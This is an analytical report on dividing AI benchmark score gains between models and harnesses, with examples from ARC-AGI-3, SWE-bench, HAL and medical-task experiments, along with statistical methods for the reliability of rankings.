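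There is still little evidence that complex systems gain more from stronger models. Goemans and colleagues cite an elaborate scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. This shows that attackers can build such systems, but not that the scaffold would have added less to a weaker model. Rodionov's labyrinths offer a small controlled comparison, in which some agents played seven tutorial labyrinths before the final one and could use that experience in it. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both reasoning settings. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the lower of its two settings and had small, mixed effects at the higher one.

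## Dividing a jump in scores between model and harness

Companies often release a new model and a new harness together. If the old model scored 40% in the old harness and the new model scores 70% in the new one, the 30-point jump could come from the model, the harness or both. Separating their effects requires also testing the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old harness.

### A two-by-two table

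Suppose an evaluator runs the missing tests and gets these invented results.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 48% | 70% |

The evaluator can now start from 40% and change one thing at a time. If the model changes first, the score rises by 8 points, then by another 22 when the harness changes. If the harness changes first, the score rises by 10 points, then by another 20 when the model changes. The model's share of the jump is therefore 8 or 20 points, depending on the order.

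The two answers differ because the new harness helps the new model more. It adds 10 points to the old model's score and 22 to the new model's, and the difference of 12 points is called the interaction. If $S_{mh}$ is the score, with $m=1$ for the new model and $h=1$ for the new harness, then

$$\text{interaction}=S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00}=70-48-50+40=12.$$

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that makes a model verify its work. Such a harness helps a model that is often wrongly confident more than it helps a cautious one.

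Averaging the two orders gives the model $(8+20)/2=14$ points and the harness $(10+22)/2=16$, which add up to 30. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It gives each change the effect it has alone plus half of the 12-point interaction. The equal split is only a convention, because neither change produces any of those 12 points without the other. An analyst could instead report 8 points from the model alone, 10 from the harness alone and 12 from the combination.

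The average of 14 points may be the wrong figure for practical decisions. A company that has to keep its old harness would gain 8 points by buying the new model, and one that has already changed its harness would gain 20.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the four scores were 50%, 73%, 73% and 88%. In percentage points, the interaction is −8, as if each change made the other less useful. In log-odds, each change adds about 1 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. In the first example, the interaction is positive on both scales, so the new harness does seem to suit the new model.

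Sampling error is largest for the interaction, because it combines the errors of all four scores. If each score in the first example came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −7 to 31 points, and the interval for the model's average share from about 4 to 24. Running all four combinations on the same tasks usually narrows both intervals.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

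In 2026, two record scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games run by the non-profit ARC Prize, raised this problem. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.16% for Anthropic's model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had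 to work out the game again each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

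ARC Prize didn't name a harness when it published the Opus 5 score, but it almost certainly used the Standard one. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, and ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter results with Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that official scores excluded added harnesses and that Opus 5 would probably have scored higher in Claude Code.

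The reasoning settings differed too. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at High effort, while Astra's 62.7% came from its Max setting. At High effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness. The table below uses that score and assumes that the harness did not change between July and September.

| Model, at High effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
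| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8% | 99.9% |

The missing result is Opus 5's score in the Provider Adapter harness. Without it, the jump can be divided in only one order, in which changing the model first adds about 25 points and changing the harness then adds 45. If the adapter would not have helped Opus 5 at all, averaging the two orders would attribute 47 of the 70 points to the model. If the adapter would have raised Opus 5 to 99.9% as well, the model's share would be only 12 points.

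A result from outside ARC Prize suggests that Opus 5 could score much higher with a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 completed every level in its open-source agent toolkit. This result can't fill the missing cell because the toolkit isn't the Provider Adapter harness. The claim is also the vendor's own and presumably based on the public games, since ARC Prize doesn't publicly release the games it uses for official scores. But it is a good reason not to assume the missing score is near 30%.

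Scores for two OpenAI models provide a fuller but rougher table. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the 25 public games in July. Its score rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra, also at Max effort, scored 62.7% and 98.6% in ARC Prize's two harnesses. Of the 85 points between the lowest and highest scores, the model accounts for 49 and the harness for 36 if the model is changed first, or 60 and 25 if the harness is changed first. Averaging the two orders gives about 55 points for the model and 30 for the harness.

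These shares are approximate because OpenAI built its own harness for Sol and used different games. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder than the unpublished ones, and ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets when it verifies a score. Even if both of Sol's scores were 15 points higher, the model would account for about 40 points of the jump to Astra, more than the harness's 30.

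Many news reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's official 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

### Reasoning effort as a second factor

The two-by-two method works for any two changes, including those within a single model. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses, so every cell in this table has a score.

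| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from None to Max adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter harness, an interaction of about −26 points. The split between effort and harness therefore depends on which is changed first. Averaged over the two orders, effort accounts for about 15 of the 63 points between the lowest and highest of these four scores, and the harness for about 49.

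Part of the negative interaction is a ceiling effect, since a score of 96.7% leaves little room for improvement. The gains from the two changes may also overlap, because a model can use extra effort to reconstruct earlier reasoning it has lost, which it doesn't need to do if it still has that reasoning.

The better results did not come from spending more on computation. At High effort, the run with the Provider Adapter harness cost less than half as much as the run with the Standard harness. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

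### What OpenAI and ARC Prize conclude

OpenAI treats the higher scores as more accurate because it trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning from move to move and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long. On this view, much of Sol's confusion came from the harness rather than the model. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings people use in practice. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents a score of 99.9% as reaching the top of the benchmark.

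ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels and regards them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models through one interface. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but did not claim that the model was an artificial general intelligence.

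ARC Prize's original reason for excluding special harnesses was that a human engineer's ideas about the games could raise a score. That concern barely applies to the Provider Adapter harness, which contains nothing about any game. Preserving a model's own reasoning counts as revealing an ability rather than supplying one, under the tests for telling the two apart. The Standard score is still informative, but it partly measures how well a model can write notes to replace the reasoning it has lost.

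The Standard harness may not have treated all models equally either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to models through an older API that lacked features available in Claude's. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If Claude's API did preserve more of the model's reasoning, the comparison between Opus 5 and OpenAI's models would include a difference in harness even within the Standard column.

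### Three designs for comparing models

Evaluators who want to compare models can choose among three designs.

| Design | What the evaluator runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Locked harness | Every model in one harness | Which model does best in this harness? |
| Best harness for each | Each model in the harness that suits it most | Which combination of model and harness performs best? |
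| Full grid | Every model in every harness | How much does each part contribute, and does the ranking change? |

A locked-harness comparison rules out software differences as the cause of a gap in scores, so it is a good way to track progress from one model to the next. But its ranking applies only to the harness the evaluator chose. In an extreme case, that harness can completely hide the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, which tests agents on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100 with this scaffold, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

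The grader was also flawed. It checked the format of a submission and the agent's account of its work but not the records, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. When the team gave the decisions back to the models and compared the models' records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Repairing only the grader left all seven models in a follow-up test tied, because the scaffold was still doing the task for them. Changing only the scaffold meant the old grader still scored the results incorrectly. Dividing the credit equally between the two repairs would make little sense, because neither was enough by itself. The case also shows that a change in the grader can contribute to a jump in scores, along with changes in the model and harness. If all three change, a full comparison has eight combinations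 rather than four.

Testing each model in its best harness comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, so it is useful for questions about misuse or about which product to buy. But nobody can be sure of having found the best harness. If an evaluator spends three weeks on one model and two days on another, the result partly reflects that difference in effort. If a company provides the harness for its own model, some of the model's lead may be due to its engineers' work on the harness.

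A full grid fills in the missing cells and shows how a model's score changes from one harness to another. Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting how often two models swap ranks. Full grids are expensive, though, and Starace's GAIA study needed thousands of runs. The average contributions of model and harness also depend on which harnesses are included, and a single broken one can make harnesses in general look more important than they are.

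### Models trained for a particular harness

The designs give different answers when developers train their models for different harnesses. In this invented example, one developer trained model A in harness X, and another trained model B in harness Y.

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% |

When both models run in harness X, model A leads by 10 points. When both run in harness Y, model B leads by 20. When each runs in its own harness, B leads by 5. Whether B is the better model therefore depends on which harness people will use. A third harness that neither developer trained on would not necessarily be fairer, because it could still resemble one company's harness more than the other's, and it would probably lower both scores.

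Training a model for a particular harness also makes the two causes harder to separate, because it changes the model but may help only in that harness. In a two-by-two table, such a benefit appears as an interaction between model and harness. In OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3, for example, its models had learned to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the official harness removed.

This also limits what the missing ARC-AGI-3 cell could show. The Provider Adapter harness connects each model to its own developer's memory features, so Opus 5 would use Anthropic's features rather than the ones Astra used. An Anthropic model couldn't use OpenAI's preserved reasoning. Filling the cell would therefore compare each model in its own developer's set-up, and the interaction between model and harness would include any difference in quality between the two companies' features.

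A more controlled test could add parts that work with any model. For example, an evaluator could change the Standard harness so that each model summarizes old messages instead of losing them, and run both models with and without that change. This would fill all four cells for one feature of the harness, but it would not measure the effect of retained reasoning, which only the developers can provide.

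### The best of five equal harnesses

Some of a reported jump may have no cause except chance. Suppose a team tries five harnesses on 50 tasks, each harness has a true success rate of 50%, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of five independent scores is expected to be about 1.16 standard errors above the average:

$$0.50+1.16\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.58.$$

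The winning harness will therefore probably score near 58%, even though all five are equally good. In about 41% of such contests, at least one harness will solve 30 or more tasks and appear to beat the true rate by at least 10 points. If the team runs the winning harness again, its expected score is 50%.

More harnesses make the problem worse, and more tasks reduce it. With 20 equally good harnesses and 50 tasks, the expected top score is about 63%. With five harnesses and 500 tasks, it is about 53%.

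These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume independent errors, whereas some tasks are easy for every harness and others are too hard for all of them. If the model always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining ten, the true rate is still 50%, but the expected best of five is only about 54%.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from single runs, since ARC Prize doesn't average over repeats. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six scores in the Provider Adapter harness, one per effort level, and the differences among those six are too small to interpret. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap between the harnesses, because the Provider Adapter score was higher at every effort level, by 36 to 81 points. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at Low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. Low effort might really be worse in that harness,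 but a rerun could show that one of the two runs was unusual.

### Checking a reported jump

The following checks can help identify what caused a jump in scores. The first ones need only published information or existing records, and can make the later, more laborious ones unnecessary.

1. **Compare the conditions.** List the model, harness, reasoning effort, task set and grader for both scores. If only one of them differs, no division is needed. If several do, look for published scores that fill the missing cells, as ARC Prize's 54.8% does for Astra at High effort.
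2. **Read the runs that changed.** Compare records from tasks that only the newer combination solved. A solved task may turn out to depend on a hint in the prompt, a corrected grader or cheating.
3. **Equalise the budgets.** Give both combinations the same limits on tokens, time and attempts. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at 10,000 dollars, but each of the 12 Astra runs cost more than 17,000. If Opus 5 had to stay within the cap, it was at a disadvantage. Equal spending and equal tokens are different conditions when prices differ, so it's best to report both.
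4. **Rerun both ends of the comparison.** Repeat the old combination as well as the new one, and leave out the run that led the team to pick the winner. With 50 tasks at a 50% success rate, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of up to 10 points. Five runs of each can reduce this to about 4.5.
5. **Fill the missing cells.** Run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one. Report all four scores, then the shares for both orders, before giving an average. If the new harness depends on one developer's private features, the closest substitute for another model should have its own label.
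6. **Use fresh tasks.** Freeze the harness and repeat the four combinations on tasks that nobody used to develop it. Reruns can only show that a gain is real on the original tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which a hand-made harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game its designers knew. On an unfamiliar game, the same model scored zero.

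## How much harness choice changes scores and rankings

A two-by-two table divides only one jump in scores between model and harness, so it can't show whether harnesses generally matter as much as models. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that changing the harness often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. Their claim, the "Binding Constraint Thesis", covers leading models of similar ability on long tasks, where an agent has to use tools and recover from errors over many steps.

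Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard scaffold, SEAL, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models when all ran in SEAL.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with an analogy to control systems. The model receives only the text that the harness gives it, so the harness determines how soon the model gets evidence of an error and how much of the task stays in its context. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that recovery after a mistake depends on the harness. The claim about recovery is too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer ended long tasks early, even though the harness had not changed, and a capable model can rerun its tests even when the harness doesn't prompt it to.

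### Three models in three harnesses

The thesis compares two variances. Harness variance, $HV(M)$, measures how much one model's scores vary across harnesses, and model variance, $MV(H)$, measures how much the scores in one harness vary across models. In a full grid of models and harnesses, the total variance of the score $B$ splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B)=\operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big]+\operatorname{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big]+\text{interaction}.$$

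The first part comes from differences between the models' average scores, and the second from differences between the harnesses' averages.

Zhang and colleagues tested the thesis on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The Minimal harness kept the whole history, described every tool at length and passed on raw error messages. The Improved harness summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried failed tool calls. The Full harness also checked the agent's work at each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

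| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average harness variance was 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average model variance of 2.37. The harness accounts for about 88% of the total variance in these scores, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, and the model for 3%.

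The ranking also changed with the harness. GLM-5.1 was last in the Improved harness and first in the Full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum without ties, because any two models must rank in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses. But if the three models were equally good and their order in each harness were random, there would still be 4.5 reversals on average.

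The gaps between the models are also too small to establish an order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard typically get different results on 61 of the 500 problems. At that rate, two models would differ on about 12 of 100 problems, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. No two models in the same harness were more than 5 points apart. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from Minimal to Full are harder to attribute to chance, especially since all three models improved.

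### Close models, weak harnesses and selected examples

The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models Zhang and colleagues chose. They picked three with almost identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the model variance was bound to be small. Adding a fourth model that scored 10 points below the average of the other three in every harness would reduce the ratio to about 0.9. The thesis excludes models of very different ability, but it has no independent test of which models are comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these leaderboard scores themselves depend on harnesses.

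The weak baseline, the Minimal harness, matters less, but it does inflate the ratio, which falls to about 3.3 without it. Runs in that harness often found a plausible repair but then used up their 50 steps or lost track of earlier information. The other two harnesses may also have been weak. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in the Full harness, while Lin and colleagues' starting harness, which had only a command-line tool, reached 75.2% on the full benchmark. This comparison is rough because the reasoning settings and budgets probably differed, but part of the measured variance may come from using a poor harness rather than from choosing between good ones.

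The published examples are also a selected group. Zhang and colleagues list eight harness changes, all of them improvements, and several come from companies describing their own products. Grok 4, for instance, scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a standard scaffold and 72% to 75% in one from its developer, xAI. People are less likely to publish a harness change that made no difference, though METR did report finding no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds.

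The WarpGrep example doesn't support the point about rankings. This search tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models on SWE-bench Pro, and Zhang and colleagues report that it reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models gained that much, they could have changed places only if they started within about 0.1 points of each other. If only one had the tool, the comparison doesn't show that the tool suits that model better.

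The experiment and the examples support the claim that an ordinary change of harness can easily outweigh the differences between models that are nearly equal. They don't show how often this happens across all the models someone might want to compare.

### The SWE-bench submissions

Liu and colleagues had a wider range of models and scaffolds but no control over how people combined them, because they analysed published results rather than running models themselves. The results came from 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025, which the benchmark's official software had graded on the same 500 problems. Even after correcting inconsistent names by hand, they could identify a single model for only 61 of the submissions. Those 61 covered 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

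| Comparison | Median range |
|---|---|
| One model in different scaffolds | 15.6 points |
| Different models in one scaffold | 12.0 points |
| Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model | 5.4 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and had the widest range of scores, solving between 168 and 317 problems depending on the scaffold, a difference of almost 30 percentage points. The top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points.

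The figure for repeat submissions is a rough measure of how much scores vary when the names of the model and scaffold stay the same. It is based on five combinations, for which the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 13 to 116 problems. The variation reflects changes teams made to their scaffolds between submissions as well as chance. The largest gap was for EPAM's AI/Run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 problems in three submissions.

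Scaffolds weren't assigned to models at random, so these ranges don't isolate the scaffold's effect. Each team chose its own model, token budget and amount of tuning. A skilled team might spend months adapting a scaffold to a popular model and make several attempts at each problem, while another team submits the same model after a weekend's work. The gap between their scores would reflect skill, effort and computation as well as the scaffold's design. The 73 submissions without a usable model label may also differ from the rest. The comparison of 15.6 with 12.0 is uncertain too, because a range usually widens as entries are added, and the numbers of scaffolds per model and models per scaffold varied.

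Liu and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each scaffold and each language model adds a fixed number of points. It matched the data closely ($R^2=0.989$), but it had 16 free parameters for only 20 combinations, so even random scores would give an $R^2$ of about 0.79 on average. The fitted effects spanned 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for language models, and Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two ranges are of similar size.

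Liu and colleagues found better evidence that some scaffolds suit particular models. In nine cases, two scaffolds had both run with the same two models, so they could calculate the interaction, meaning how much the gap between the scaffolds changed with the model. Six interactions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. AI/Run solved 95 more problems than another scaffold, SWE-agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. In two other cases, the better scaffold with one model was the worse one with the other. Both reversals involved AI/Run, whose results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had varied by 116 problems, so the reversals may partly reflect changes between versions. Five interactions were still significant when only the best submission for each combination of scaffold and model was used.

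### When a scaffold changes every score but not the order

A large scaffold effect need not change a ranking if it is similar across models. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models on nine agent benchmarks. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either scaffold. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so its score fell relative to both.

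The 34-point loss that the first two models share is a uniform effect, and it cancels when someone subtracts one model's score from the other's. The extra loss for o4-mini is an interaction, which doesn't cancel. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, turned this distinction into a formula for how far a ranking of models can be trusted. They used generalizability theory, a statistical method for separating lasting differences in test results from those that depend on the conditions of the test. For a benchmark with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

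$$E\rho_M^2=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The other terms in the denominator are sources of error: some models are better at particular tasks ($\sigma_{IM}^2$), some do better in particular scaffolds ($\sigma_{MA}^2$), and the rest is unexplained variation ($\sigma_e^2$). A reliability of 1 means that the test conditions add no error to the models' relative standing. The formula omits the average difference between scaffolds, $\sigma_A^2$, which is correct only if every model runs in the same scaffolds. If one model runs in a good scaffold and another in a poor one, the difference between the scaffolds also affects the models' order.

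More tasks reduce only the terms that contain $n_i$. With unlimited tasks, the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}.$$

In an invented example where $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ all equal 1 and $\sigma_e^2$ equals 3.3, the reliability with 100 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.66. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but testing the same 100 tasks in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.79.

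Someone choosing a complete system, meaning a model together with its scaffold, has a different question. For that person, a good scaffold or a good match is a real advantage, so Hardy and colleagues count $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ as part of the signal. If $V$ is the sum of these two and $\sigma_M^2$, and $W$ is the sum of the variances that depend on the task, the reliability of the system ranking is

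$$E\rho_{MA}^2=\frac{V}{V+W/n_i}.$$

$W$ consists of $\sigma_{IM}^2$, $\sigma_e^2$ and a new term, $\sigma_{IA}^2$, for the variance that arises because some scaffolds do better on particular tasks. If $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_{IA}^2$ also equal 1 in the invented example, the same 100 tasks rank systems with a reliability of 0.98.

### What the leaderboard data show

Hardy and colleagues applied these formulas to 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

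| Measure | Range across the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reliability of rankings of systems | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Reliability of rankings of models | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| Most that unlimited extra tasks would add to the model rankings | 0.10 |

Model rankings were least reliable on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise their reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 on only two of the nine benchmarks.

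Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of models if both ran the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate precisely how scaffolds vary. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models and two scaffolds produced only 14 combinations, so just one model had run in both. The contrast between rankings of systems and rankings of models is well supported, but reliability estimates for individual benchmarks are often imprecise.

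When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, they found about a 50% probability that average differences between models were larger than those between scaffolds, so the study doesn't settle which matters more. Scaffolds did seem to affect which tasks an agent solved. There was an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more across scaffolds than across models. A model can therefore get similar total scores with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each, which matters to an evaluator concerned about one specific task.

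### Five harnesses on medical tasks

In a more balanced experiment, the model accounted for a much larger share of the variance than Zhang and colleagues found. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, October 2026) tested five open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters, each in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. The 107 tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and hospital administration in a web browser. Every combination of model, harness and task was run three times, for a total of 8,025 runs.

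| Source of variance | Zhang and colleagues' coding grid | Medical tasks, average of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 58% |
| Harness | 88% | 12% |
| Interaction | 9% | 12% |
| Repeat runs | Averaged out | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues' ratio divides the average harness variance by the average model variance. Wang and colleagues also proved that if every model runs in every harness, the interaction contributes equally to both variances, so which is larger depends only on the average differences between harnesses and between models. With the shares in the table, the ratio for the medical tasks would be about $(12+12)/(58+12)$, or 0.34. The actual ratio ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the four groups of tasks, so changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did in every group.

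The five models were not leading models of nearly equal ability, so this doesn't refute the thesis, but it confirms how much the choice of models affects the answer. When Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio for only three of the five, it rose to 1.45 on the patient-history tasks.

Harnesses also differed in how often a run ended with an answer, which has little to do with medical skill. For each model on the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared scores on the questions the model had answered in every harness. In eight of the ten cases, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, the share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points. With Qwen3.6, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. An evaluator might treat many of these as spurious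 failures and fix them, which would shrink the harness's share of the variance.

No harness was best for every model or every kind of task. The leading harness was significantly better than the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task group. A developer's own harness wasn't always a good match for its model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the browser tasks in OpenAI's Codex, but 26% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

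Small harness features can have large effects on scores. The Hermes harness required the model to find tools through a search function, and turning this off raised Qwen3.6's success rate on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

### One configuration, run twice

In a small grid of models and harnesses, a harness can look important when much of the difference is due to chance. In their ComtradeBench paper, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the thesis) also tested three models on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They ran each model once with each of τ-bench's four standard scaffolds, on the same 15 tasks.

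| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267 across scaffolds, and its rank changed too. But each task is worth 0.067, so that range amounts to four tasks. The team then reran Sonnet with tool calling without changing anything, and it scored 0.867 instead of 0.733 because two tasks that had failed now succeeded. If the second run had come first, Sonnet's range across scaffolds would have been 0.333 rather than 0.2.

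The difference between the best and worst scaffold was not statistically significant for any model. The most consistent result was that ReAct came last for all three models, which would happen about 6% of the time if the scaffolds were equally good and the models' results independent. The team attributes 2.9% of the variance to scaffolds and 0.8% to models, but says only the order of these figures is meaningful. Even the order is weak evidence, since chance alone could produce average shares of up to about 1.7% for scaffolds and 1.1% for models.

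### Scores, rankings and deployed systems

When a decision depends on the score itself, any effect of the harness matters, even one that is the same for every model. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a better harness raises every model's score by 10 points. The ranking stays the same, but a model that scored 55% now exceeds the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that exact scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks.

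A ranking of models is easier to defend when the gaps are large and the order is the same in several harnesses. Running every model in one harness removes effects that are the same for all models, but leaves the interaction between model and harness, which Starace also found on GAIA. More varied tasks can help when ranking models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their adjusted ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average of HAL scores did, although those comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models. Many pairs of neighbouring models still had close to an even chance of being in the wrong order.

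For deployed systems, the harness is part of what people use, so evaluators don't need to separate its contribution from the model's. The high reliability of HAL's system rankings supports choosing a system near the top over one near the bottom, but it doesn't mean that a leaderboard can distinguish between the top systems. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best SWE-bench Verified submissions all solved the same 285 problems and failed the same 51, leaving only 164 on which their results differed. A standard measure of how consistently the problems rank the systems, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.994 for all 134 submissions to 0.475 for the top ten.

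They also tested each neighbouring pair in the top thirty by looking only at problems that one system solved and the other didn't. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. On a larger SWE-bench test, with 2,294 problems and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Buyers can use the leaderboard to rule out weak systems, but have to choose among the leaders on other grounds, such as cost or a trial on their own tasks. The trial should use the version they will deploy, since AI/Run's score with one model rose by 23 points between its first and last submissions.

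## Estimating how much capability remains unelicited

A leaderboard can show which existing harness works best with a model, but not what the model would score in a harness nobody has built. To estimate the elicitation gap at release, an evaluator has to estimate that score.

An untried method may still work, however many others have failed. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 strategies drawn at random from a large pool, and 1% of the pool would produce a big improvement. The chance that all 100 fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A second team that draws another 100 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. In practice, a team tends to try variations on its own ideas instead of drawing at random, so its later failures are weaker evidence than its early ones.

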